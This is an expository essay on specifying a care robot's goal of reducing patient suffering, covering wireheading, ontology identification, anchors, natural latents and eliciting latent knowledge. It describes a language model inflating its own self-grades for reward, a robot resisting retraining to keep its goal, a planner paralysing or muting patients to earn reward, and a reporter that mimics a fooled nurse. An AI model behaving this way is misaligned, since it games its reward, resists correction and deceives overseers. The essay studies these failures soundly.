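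Agents could earn more by reaching the goal than by giving up on the maze. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, however often it pressed the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained policies stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than found a clever way to cheat. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents solved the first maze again in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 left 17 of 20 runs unsolved. These agents did not have belief-based rewards, but the experiment shows why a proof about the best plan does not establish what a trained policy will do.

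Training can also change the robot's judgement. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), two small language models answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 on summarising news articles, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade set the reward. The model was therefore overconfident even when its grades earned no reward, and rewarding them made this worse.

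Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because it fits its model to its record of actions and observations, regardless of the resulting utility. If training also adjusted a robot's beliefs to increase its reward, the robot could learn to overestimate a patient's comfort.

### Writing a goal for a model that does not exist yet

Hibbard's agent needs its utility function from the start, but it has to learn the model that function depends on. Designers can program a complete model of chess in advance, but not of a hospital. Hibbard therefore proposes that designers write specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. A specification could be text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In Hibbard's example, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

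In the small artificial world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard notes that a specification might match nothing or several things, in which case the agent would fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He assumes that designers will know enough about the physical world to avoid this, and he leaves the matching procedure to other research. For suffering, finding a match is most of the difficulty, because a learned model may not contain any single variable that corresponds to it.

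### When the model changes

A robot that keeps learning will revise its model, and each revision can change the meaning of its goal. Everitt and colleagues analyse this in a version of Hibbard's design that they call belief-based rewards. The reward function computes a number directly from the agent's belief state, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network.

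Suppose that the robot is 90% sure that the patient is comfortable, and its model encodes this as (0.9, 0.1). The reward function gives more reward when the first number is higher. After further training, the model might encode the same belief, about the same patient and from the same evidence, as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then give more reward when the robot believes that the patient is suffering.

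If the robot takes future revisions of its model into account when it plans, it may have an incentive to preserve its current model, because a robot with a different model would pursue a different goal. It might then resist training that would improve its understanding of pain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the same conflict, in which an agent might remove the updates from its own design to protect its current, approximate utility function.

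Alternatively, designers can build the robot to plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions. They draw a causal diagram and check for a path from an action, through a future model, to the reward, because the incentive can exist only if there is such a path. However, this agent would not prevent the harmful switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) either, so somebody would have to check after each revision that the reward function still reads the beliefs correctly.

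### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

Removing the incentive to change the model solves input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the robot has done its job. Otherwise, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent can seek out belief states that the reward function misclassifies.

For example, suppose the reward function uses a number in the robot's model that was high for comfortable patients throughout testing but represents whether the patient is lying still. A planner will predict that a muscle relaxant raises its reward, and it will give the drug. Its beliefs may all be accurate, including the belief that the patient is in agony. In the earlier notation, a good planner has no reason to increase *Z* − *Ẑ*, the error in estimating the quantity the reward function uses, but the gap *S* − *Z* between suffering and that quantity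 remains.

Everitt and Hutter expected this to be hard to prevent in neural networks, whose internal states their designers can't easily interpret. They proposed a safeguard that does not require reading those states. For each action, the agent predicts what score it will receive and what score the resulting situation would deserve, given its uncertainty about the designers' goals. It is allowed to take the action only if the two predictions agree. If a robot predicts a 99% chance of a perfect score after covering the lens, but only a 40% chance that the situation would deserve one, it is not allowed to cover the lens.

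They proved that an agent restricted in this way optimises the state of the world rather than the evidence. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to give the agent suitable initial beliefs about the goals. Their set-up also includes a judge who sees the true state and scores it before any tampering, and no such judge is available for another person's suffering.

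### Errors in the world model

A planner can also do harm without any flaw in the reward function. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. Planning makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because a planner chooses the action with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot can choose among 20 useless drugs and has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that any given one relieves pain. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and if one does, the robot will choose it.

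Learned world models make errors that can mislead a planner. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested two such models on recorded actions and their outcomes. For many of these actions, a search found an alternative that the model rated as a better match for the recorded outcome than the recorded action. Such alternatives did not reproduce that outcome when run in a simulator.

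An overall measure of accuracy may miss the error that matters. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to work out which of two goals was active, and added noise only to its belief about that. In 240 attempts, the agent ended in a hazard 35 times and ran out of time 8 times, and its total prediction error did not predict which attempts would fail. A care robot might likewise predict almost everything its camera records and still be wrong about whether the patient is in pain.

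Errors also build up when a robot plans further ahead. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in predicted total reward. The part caused by errors in predicting the next state can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the part caused by errors in calculating the reward grows in proportion to the number of steps. Planning 60 minutes ahead instead of 10 could therefore multiply the first part by 36 and the second by 6.

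### Suffering that leaves no trace in the record

More data can correct a mistaken belief about a drug, but only if the drug's effects on suffering show up in something the robot can observe. Everitt and colleagues note that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. For a model trained to predict observations, representing suffering is useful only if suffering affects some possible future observation.

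A drug could paralyse patients and erase their memory of the next hour but leave them in pain. If nothing the robot can record, then or later, distinguishes this drug from a true anaesthetic, adding a variable for the pain would make the robot's model longer without improving its predictions of the record. Hibbard's first formula would therefore select the model without the variable, and the robot would have no basis for preferring the anaesthetic.

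When evidence could be available but is missing, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent an incentive to make its results visible. In their simulated example, an agent can cover its view with fake diamonds but can also clear them away, so it has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds in its model. A care robot could similarly keep its camera clean and ask patients how they feel. But it could also wake them every hour to ask, which is the kind of overjustification Lang and colleagues describe. It would also get no reward for relieving the pain of a patient who can never give a clear answer.

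## Finding the variable that stands for suffering

Even when a patient's pain leaves traces in the robot's record, the designers have to determine which part of the robot's world model represents that pain. An ontology is the set of things and variables that a person or model uses to represent the world. People describe a patient in terms of pain, fear and comfort, while a learned model may use millions of unnamed numbers. The ontology identification problem is how to connect a goal stated in human terms to the right structure in such a model.

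In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits Peter de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. In 2011, de Blanc considered an agent whose goals refer to objects in an ontology that its programmers understand. If the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, it can't evaluate anything in the new ontology until it has translated its goals into it.

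### Diamonds, atoms and nuclei

Yudkowsky's standard example involves diamond rather than feelings. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website he set up to explain AI safety, describes an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty lies in the goal.

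The programmers could still fail because they don't know what carbon is ultimately made of, or because they can't find carbon in the agent's model. Suppose the model is an arbitrary program that predicts what a webcam will show next. The programmers can interpret its output, because they know what a webcam picture is, but they can't tell which of its internal numbers stand for carbon.

They might therefore dictate how the agent represents the world. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and let the agent consider only models made of indivisible atoms. Each atom in a model has a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

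Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on counting carbon atoms. The agent can't do this, because none of the models it may consider contains protons. The simplest explanation it can consider is that the world consists of indivisible atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer world. Real diamond no longer matters to it, because its model treats real diamond as only a pattern inside the computer.

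Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. A formula would also have to settle new cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some parts of a human mind but not others. More accurate measurements of chimpanzee brains would not answer that question, because it is partly about what people value.

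The care robot could run into the problem without discovering any new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds out what lies beneath quarks. The robot's model might similarly start with a single variable for how bad the patient feels, then replace it with a dozen variables for sleep, appetite, muscle tension and mood that predict the record better.

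Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the page that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which makes it tempting to write the goal directly in terms of the model's parts. He thought an AI would learn from experience what a word refers to, and would update the reference in the same way when its model of physics changed. He agreed that getting agents to care about the real world is a problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it. His objection works well for diamond, because a chemist can supply as many confirmed examples as the learner needs, but it doesn't explain what an AI would learn the word "suffering" from.

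### Values that refer to a person's own model

Hibbard noted that a specification might match nothing, and Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent told to find the sister of someone who has none. AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks human values raise a general problem of this kind. In *The Pointers Problem*, he starts from the fact that people care mostly about things they infer, as Hibbard does about his dogs' happiness. They even care whether strangers are happy when they will never find out. Human values are therefore functions of latent variables in people's world models. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

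Some human concepts clearly correspond to something in the world. Examining one tree helps anyone, even an alien, predict what other trees are like, so other minds could find the same pattern. But if there are no ghosts, an AI can't fulfill someone's wish for ghosts to be happy.

Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI that tries to help someone. If it uses that person's model of the world, it inherits their mistakes, but its own, better model may not define the variables they care about. Asking people to choose doesn't solve this, because their choices depend on what they believe. If the AI asks people to rank several possible worlds from pictures, they will probably miss a genocide that the pictures don't show. They will also rank a world lower if its newspapers print photographs of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

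Suffering exists, but the word may cover several things that a better model would distinguish. The designers would then have to choose among them.

### No agreed definition and no direct label

The programmers in Yudkowsky's example agreed on what diamond was, but pain is harder to define. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as an unpleasant experience that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. This definition links pain to damage without equating the two. According to the association's notes, reproduced in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. Pain and nociception, the nervous system's signalling of danger, can each occur without the other. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* adds that people with conditions such as fibromyalgia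 feel pain although doctors can find no bodily damage, and that pain can persist after an injury has healed.

*Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* quotes a rival definition from 1999, under which pain is whatever the person experiencing it says it is. The robot could record such reports, but this definition leaves out anyone who can't speak. Critics also thought the IASP's 1979 definition excluded infants and people with dementia, and the association revised it in 2020.

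Before that revision, Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk (2018), in *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, proposed defining pain by a person's apprehension of a threat to their "bodily or existential integrity". Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, replied that none of the main criticisms justified a substantial change, though the wording could be clearer. These specialists could disagree about the definition even if they agreed about which patients were in pain.

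Suffering is harder still, because it isn't the same as pain. According to *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults*, people suffer only if they have a bad feeling and want it to stop. The paper cites a study of emergency patients in which nearly a fifth of those who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* reports that researchers disagree about whether suffering is a stronger form of unpleasantness or a separate element of pain. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* (Bueno-Gómez, 2017) defines suffering as an unpleasant or anguishing experience that severely affects a person, including at an "existential level". Which of these accounts the designers adopt determines whether the robot should do anything for a patient who calmly accepts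 severe pain.

They also can't check the robot's answers directly, as a chemist can test whether a stone is diamond. *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering* argues that biomedicine alone can't explore this suffering, and that researchers have to ask patients what it is like.

The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 that naming a latent variable makes it sound like something that exists and only needs measuring. In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he wrote that such a variable contains nothing beyond the observed variables and the assumptions of the model. He allowed that scientists may still use it to stand for something in their theories. The robot's designers therefore need a reason to treat a number in its model as suffering, apart from having labelled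 it "suffering".

### Four variables that agree on an ordinary ward

To keep the example simple, suppose the designers care only about pain. They have somehow found four variables in the robot's world model, and each might be the one they want:

- felt pain, meaning how much the patient hurts;
- tissue damage;
- reported pain, meaning what the patient says at the time;
- the observer's conclusion, meaning what a nurse would conclude from watching the patient on camera, without asking.

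On an ordinary ward, the four variables rise and fall together. A patient with a bad burn has more pain and skin damage than a patient with a mild sprain, and complains and winces more. It is unusual for one variable to be high while another is low.

| Case | Felt pain | Tissue damage | Reported pain | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic patient with cracked ribs, who keeps a calm face and says it is nothing | High | High | Low | Low |
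| Patient with phantom-limb pain long after an amputation has healed, who winces and complains | High | Low | High | High |
| Person who cannot feel pain, with a visibly broken leg | None | High | None | High |
| Patient in pain during surgery, awake but paralysed | High | High | None | None |

The choice affects what the robot does. If its reward depended on tissue damage, for instance, it would gain nothing by treating phantom-limb pain.

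The cases in the last row do happen. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* puts the rate of accidental awareness at 1 in 8,000 general anaesthetics with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. Halder and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, about 1 in 900, for awareness that patients later remember. Most aware patients feel no pain, but *Awareness During Anaesthesia* reports that a few feel excruciating pain. Paralysis can distress aware patients more than pain does, and none of the four variables measures that distress. In studies with the isolated forearm technique, patients did not spontaneously move the free arm to alert anyone.

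Suppose the designers try to choose among the four variables by checking which one best predicts a set of labels. Labelling is imperfect, so they assume that each label has a 90% chance of matching the right variable. For the burn patient, all four variables are high, so the label "in pain" has a probability of 0.9 under each. By Bayes' rule, a label changes the relative odds of two variables only if its probability differs between them. Labels from patients like this one therefore don't change the odds, however many there are.

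Two unusual patients would be enough to tell felt pain from the other three variables, if they were labelled correctly. Felt pain is high in the stoic patient and absent in the person who can't feel pain, and none of the others has that pattern. But a nurse who watches the recordings will label the stoic patient "not in pain". That label has a probability of 0.1 if the labels track felt pain and 0.9 if they track the observer's conclusion, so this one patient shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the wrong variable.

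Other sources of labels have the same defect. If patients rate themselves, the labels will track reported pain, and if surgeons grade the injuries, the labels will track tissue damage. Nobody can fill in the felt-pain column directly. Doctors can correct some labels later by asking patients after an operation whether they remember being awake. At a rate of 1 in 8,000, however, 10,000 operations with paralysing drugs would include about one patient who remembers being awake, and that patient would probably have felt no pain.

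### Anchoring the variable to one trusted sign

Designers might do better to rely on one sign that they have special reason to trust, and use it to work out what the other signs mean. Such a sign is called an anchor, an observed variable whose relation to the latent variable is known or assumed. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) wanted to recommend tweets that Twitter users value instead of tweets they click on, since people also click out of anger or temptation. The latent variable was whether a user values a tweet. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, because they assumed that nobody presses it for a tweet they value.

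The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, pressing the button must carry some information about value, whatever else the user did. Second, pressing it must not influence the user's other recorded behaviour, which is plausible because people usually press it last. Third, the actions that led up to the press must not change what the press reveals about value. The designers must also draw a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. The diagram and the anchor together define "value" in the model.

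A small calculation shows how an anchor works for pain. Suppose patients can press a button to ask for more pain relief, and that only patients in pain press it. Designers believe that patients are in pain in 30% of hours. They find that patients groan in 60% of the hours in which they press the button, and in 25% of all hours. If pressing and groaning are unrelated among patients in pain, then patients in pain groan 60% of the time. The rate for comfortable patients follows:

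(0.25 − 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 0.10.

The chance that a groaning patient is in pain is then 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. The designers have learned how strongly groaning indicates pain without using any labelled groans.

Now suppose that a quarter of the patients in pain are stoics, who neither press nor groan. Those who press still groan 60% of the time, so the average for all patients in pain falls to 45%. If comfortable patients groan 10% of the time as before, the designers will record groans in 20.5% of hours. Using the same method, they will put the chance that a silent patient is in pain at 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.795 ≈ 0.15. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.55 / 0.795 ≈ 0.21. The anchor has made the estimate too low for silent patients, including the stoics, and the designers can't detect the mistake from their data.

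A larger mistake would be visible in the results. If half of the patients in pain were stoics, the same formula would give comfortable patients an impossible groaning rate of about −3%. Milli and colleagues had the same problem with their first diagram, in which all behaviours were unrelated once value was known. Almost every probability came out negative.

A second diagram showed which actions users must take before others, such as clicking on a tweet before replying to it. Its estimates were mostly possible but strange. A click lowered the probability that the user valued the tweet from 0.5 to 0.316. Milli and colleagues realised that people often open a tweet to find out whether they want to see less like it, so a click made "See less often" more likely for reasons unrelated to value. When they added this connection, the probability that the user valued the tweet rose to 0.652 given a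 click, and from 0.570 to 0.932 given a reply.

They accepted this last diagram because its results matched their expectations, for example that a reply is better evidence of value than a click. That is a reasonable test on Twitter, where designers have a good idea of what most behaviour means. The same test would not help with a stoic or a paralysed patient if the designers shared the nurse's mistaken expectations. Milli and colleagues recommend other checks, such as comparing the estimates with users' survey answers and watching what happens once the measure is in use.

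The choice of anchor is also easy to get wrong. People may favourite a tweet because they value it, but Milli and colleagues note that they also do it to bookmark the tweet or to end a conversation. Similarly, patients might press a button for pain relief because they want to sleep, and infants can't press it at all. Once the robot's reward depends on the estimate, the robot can also leave the button out of reach.

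### Variables that carry over between models

Designers might not need to point to a variable if they could show that any good model must contain it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which something close to this is true. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. It asks when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

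They assume that each agent's variable fully explains the connection between the two observations, a condition called mediation. Once Alice knows the value of her variable, one observation gives her no further help in predicting the other. Her variable must also satisfy redundancy, which means that she could work out its value from either observation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

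Their main example is the temperature of gas in a sealed container, once it has evened out. Measuring either of two distant chunks of the gas reveals the temperature, so redundancy holds. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about their motion in the other, so mediation holds too. Whatever variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the chunks must contain all the information they share, and that includes the temperature because each chunk reveals it.

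Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could choose the first observation as his variable, since anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the second by seeing it again. Alice's variable is a function of this choice only if she can compute it from the first observation alone. Bob could also choose the second observation, so she must be able to compute her variable from that one alone too.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation is exact and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits. In one of their examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same again. The second set of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result,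 so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for the crying patients. When 30% of patients are suffering, the uncertainty about whether a patient is suffering is 0.88 bits. Suppose Alice's variable is suffering, and her observations are whether the patient cries in each of two separate minutes. Using the earlier figures, observing one minute leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The guarantee then allows Bob's variable to leave up to 1.07 bits, which is more than the uncertainty at the start.

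Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations together, and two half-hours of recording would work far better than two minutes. If every suffering patient cried in 80% of minutes, either half-hour would be almost enough to tell whether the patient was suffering. But some patients are stoics, and a silent half-hour could come from a stoic in pain or a comfortable patient. Each half-hour does show how much the patient tends to cry. That tendency also explains why the two half-hours resemble each other, so it is the natural latent. The robot's model and the designers' would both contain it, and it could be translated between them, but it would represent how much the patient tends to cry rather than whether the patient is suffering.

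Different observations would give different natural latents. For example, the latent shared by two scans of a wound might be tissue damage. To find felt pain this way, designers would need two observations that each reveal it, even in stoics and paralysed patients. They could then detect pain from either observation alone, so they would hardly need the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, but they point to evidence that different minds often settle on the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, and researchers have found many apparent human concepts inside neural networks. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely dealing with vaguer ideas such as friendship or goodness. It lists consciousness among the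 concepts its author still hopes to work through.

### Labelled examples and how far they reach

The remaining option is to teach the robot the word by example. Designers could train a reporter, a program that answers questions about the world by reading another model's internal state. They would train it on patients whose condition they can judge and then use it on the others. Arbital suggests a related method, in which an agent looks in its model for whatever caused the pictures that people labelled "diamond". That might work for diamond, but pain is in the middle of a chain of causes. A wound causes pain, which causes a groan, so "the cause of the recorded groans" could refer to either the wound or the pain.

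AI safety researchers disagree about whether any automatic method could safely extend human concepts from easy cases to hard ones. Some doubt it because of what such a method could do if used repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether a patient is free of suffering, and the method always produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't judge. Designers could add that case to the training examples and run the method again. If this always worked, they could repeat it until the reporter answered every question correctly.

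Some of those questions would be about strange cases where the answer depends on human values. If surgeons could turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. People would not want an AI to classify this dog as healthy, yet they don't mind if it classifies a mirror-image diamond as a diamond. The cases differ because people want different things from dogs and diamonds. A method that got both right would have to account for this, even though nobody had put it in the examples. The doubters therefore suspect that no such method exists, but they have not proved it.

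Critics reply that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could classify strange cases as ambiguous, and a planner could choose plans that lead to clear cases instead. The critics also find it unsurprising that assuming the method always succeeds leads to absurd results, since that assumption is already very strong. The doubters answer that deciding which cases are too strange to classify also depends on values. For example, turning a dog around is harmless but mirroring it is not, and a system can't determine which of these changes is too strange to classify without information about what matters about dogs.

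*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes being conscious at all, experiencing one's surroundings, and responding to them. The three go together in most patients whom designers could use as easy examples. Ketamine often separates them, so a patient may have vivid experiences while unaware of the operating room. A reporter trained on the easy examples could classify this patient as either awake or anaesthetised. If the reporter could recognise the case as ambiguous, the robot could at least call a doctor.

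### True answers under a wrong interpretation

Labelled examples have another weakness, which remains even if the reporter never misstates what it finds. The reporter needs an interpretation that links each word to some part of the robot's model, and training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. Linking "pain" to the variable for tissue damage makes "this burn patient is in pain" true, as the teacher said. The reporter then consistently and accurately reports tissue damage, but calls it pain. *ELK Thought Dump* treats this question of ascribing meaning as central to the problem of eliciting an AI's latent knowledge.

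More examples remove some of the wrong interpretations. Suppose the robot's model has a million internal units, each on or off at random. With ten labelled patients, the chance that a given unit matches every label is 1 in 1,024, so about 977 units will match by coincidence. With 30 patients, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any unit will. But tissue damage causes pain in ordinary patients, so a unit that tracks damage will keep matching the labels no matter how many such patients are added. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* similarly warns that probes, small classifiers that read a concept off a network's internal activations, detect correlations rather than causes and need carefully chosen data.

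Mistakes by the teacher make this worse. If a nurse labels a paralysed patient "not in pain" when the patient is in agony, training will favour a wrong interpretation that links "pain" to the observer's conclusion, because the nurse's answer is false under the correct one. A reporter might even learn a general procedure for finding, for each question, a reading of the model that makes the teacher's likely answer true. In practice, this would be hard to distinguish from a human simulator, which just predicts what the teacher would say.

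One suggested remedy is to have researchers who study the insides of neural networks explain what particular parts of the robot's model do, then train the reporter to give similar explanations for other parts. The researchers could also follow each variable from early in training, when the model was simpler and its parts easier to interpret. The reporter would then have to use the model's structure, instead of learning any translation of its variables that fits the training answers. But it would also copy the researchers' mistakes, and nobody can yet explain a large network in this much detail.

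Experts could also set the suspected pain variable to "high" by hand, leave tissue damage low, and see what the model predicts, which they can't do with labels alone. If the model predicts that the patient will sleep badly and ask for help, the variable is probably not just another measure of tissue damage. But if the model was trained only on ordinary patients, whose pain matches their tissue damage, its predictions may be a poor guide to real patients with phantom-limb pain.

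## Reporting what is true or what a human would conclude

Even if everyone agrees on what "suffering" refers to and the robot's world model contains a variable for it, the designers still have to get the robot to report that variable. They can train it only on answers that people supply. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it believes about matters its trainers can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an example about guarding a diamond.

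### A predictor and a reporter

In the example, a building full of sensors and machinery protects the diamond from thieves. A network called the predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and a search program looks for plans whose footage they would like. Some of those plans put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The footage looks fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the picture somewhere in its internal state, so that state contains information that people lack.

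Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to tell what happened, and hope that it also gives true answers about scenes that people can't follow.

Two different reporters would get every training question right. A direct translator converts the predictor's beliefs into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in the room, the translator checks whether any of those points contains diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the predicted footage and the list of actions. People judge the simple training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers in training, and the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

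For the care robot, the question is "Is the patient suffering?", and a nurse watching recordings might supply the training answers.

| Patient | Can the nurse tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bad burn and cries | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Sits up, eats and chats | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| In pain, after an unfamiliar drug that stops crying | No | "Yes" | "No" |
| Comfortable, with a nerve disorder that looks like wincing | No | "No" | "Yes" |

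If the robot's reward depends on a human simulator's answers, the robot can earn it by fooling a simulated nurse. Muting then earns reward again, even though the robot's world model represents the pain correctly.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with an unambiguous answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They list actors trained to look happy as one way reassuring footage could mislead people. The question "Is the patient suffering?" has a clear answer for someone in agony under a muscle relaxant, but perhaps not for someone who calmly accepts severe pain.

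### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a case in which it would produce a human simulator. The case only has to be plausible, because they want a method that works however the network reasons. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that a method would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a fully reliable method exists at about 50%. In the following January and February, their group, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample they run into.

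One idea in the original report is to get labels from someone who carried out the deception. A doctor who has secretly given a volunteer a muscle relaxant can label the recording correctly when a watching nurse could not, so a reporter that copies the nurse would lose points. But a reporter could instead copy an ideal observer who knows everything that doctors know and considers every drug they might have used. That reporter would label all the doctor's recordings correctly but fail when the robot discovers a drug effect that no doctor understands. AI assistants could teach the doctors more, but training a network may still uncover some effects more efficiently than any process that people can follow.

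Another idea is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. However, that rule may get longer as the predictor gets bigger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents a patient as billions of interacting molecules, the rule for finding pain among them could be longer than a description of how nurses read faces.

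Designers could also penalise reporters for using information that the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor works out last, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the patient's condition. This penalty can fail when the nurse's belief is predictable before the truth is. Suppose the robot gives a muscle relaxant at noon and changes a dressing at ten past. By noon it is certain that the nurse will see a calm face, but the predictor has not yet worked out whether changing the dressing will hurt. A reporter could answer "no" as soon as it finds either that the patient will be comfortable or that the nurse will think so. It would often finish before the direct translator and so receive a smaller penalty.

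Some prize entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Two patients might produce identical silent recordings even though only one is in pain. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different answers.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, a starting number from which a program generates seemingly random choices. In the example of the crying patients, 8.7% of silent patients are suffering. The reporter could use the seed to pick 8.7% of silent patients and answer "yes" for them. Its answers would vary as much as the true ones but would be unrelated to who is in pain, so it would miss about 91% of the silent patients who are suffering. Training would not expose this, because the training set contains only patients about whom the nurse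 is sure. The nurse's probability of suffering for these patients is close to 0 or 1, so the reporter's random choices would almost always match the nurse's judgment.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show how variables affect one another, what an agent observes before it answers, and what its reward depends on. Because designers can't observe suffering, the reward in such a diagram has to depend on somebody's judgement of it.

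Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. If the question is about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful exactly when *Y* = *y*. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, which means that

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

Here *o* is everything the agent observes, and Pr stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. An agent counts as honest only if it gives honest answers in all circumstances.

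Their example is a football referee who relies on assistants to spot offside players. If the assistants make a rare mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. A referee who overrules a correct report, wrongly believing that the assistants have taken bribes, also makes an honest but false call.

An honest best guess can still be a poor basis for a reward. Suppose the robot loses a point whenever an honest reporter answers that the patient is suffering, and crying is the only sign. If the robot does nothing, patients cry in 31% of minutes, and the best guess in each of those minutes is "suffering". If it helps, they cry in 20.5% of minutes, and the best guess in those minutes is still "suffering", because the chance of suffering is 0.585. If the robot mutes everyone, the chance is 0.30 every minute, so the best guess is always "not suffering". Muting therefore earns a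 perfect score even though every answer is honest. Designers can avoid this by asking for the probability of suffering instead, which falls when the robot helps but not when it mutes patients. Friedl and colleagues note that questions of this kind would need a different definition of honesty.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers are the same. A "robustly capable" agent chooses the best policy however the circumstances change, and the theorem applies to agents that are close to this. If such an agent's observations always determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct.

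The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent needs a more accurate causal model as it approaches robust capability. When the observations determine the answer, an accurate model assigns the correct value a probability of 1. If the agent's probabilities are off by less than one half, the correct value still has a probability above one half and remains the best guess.

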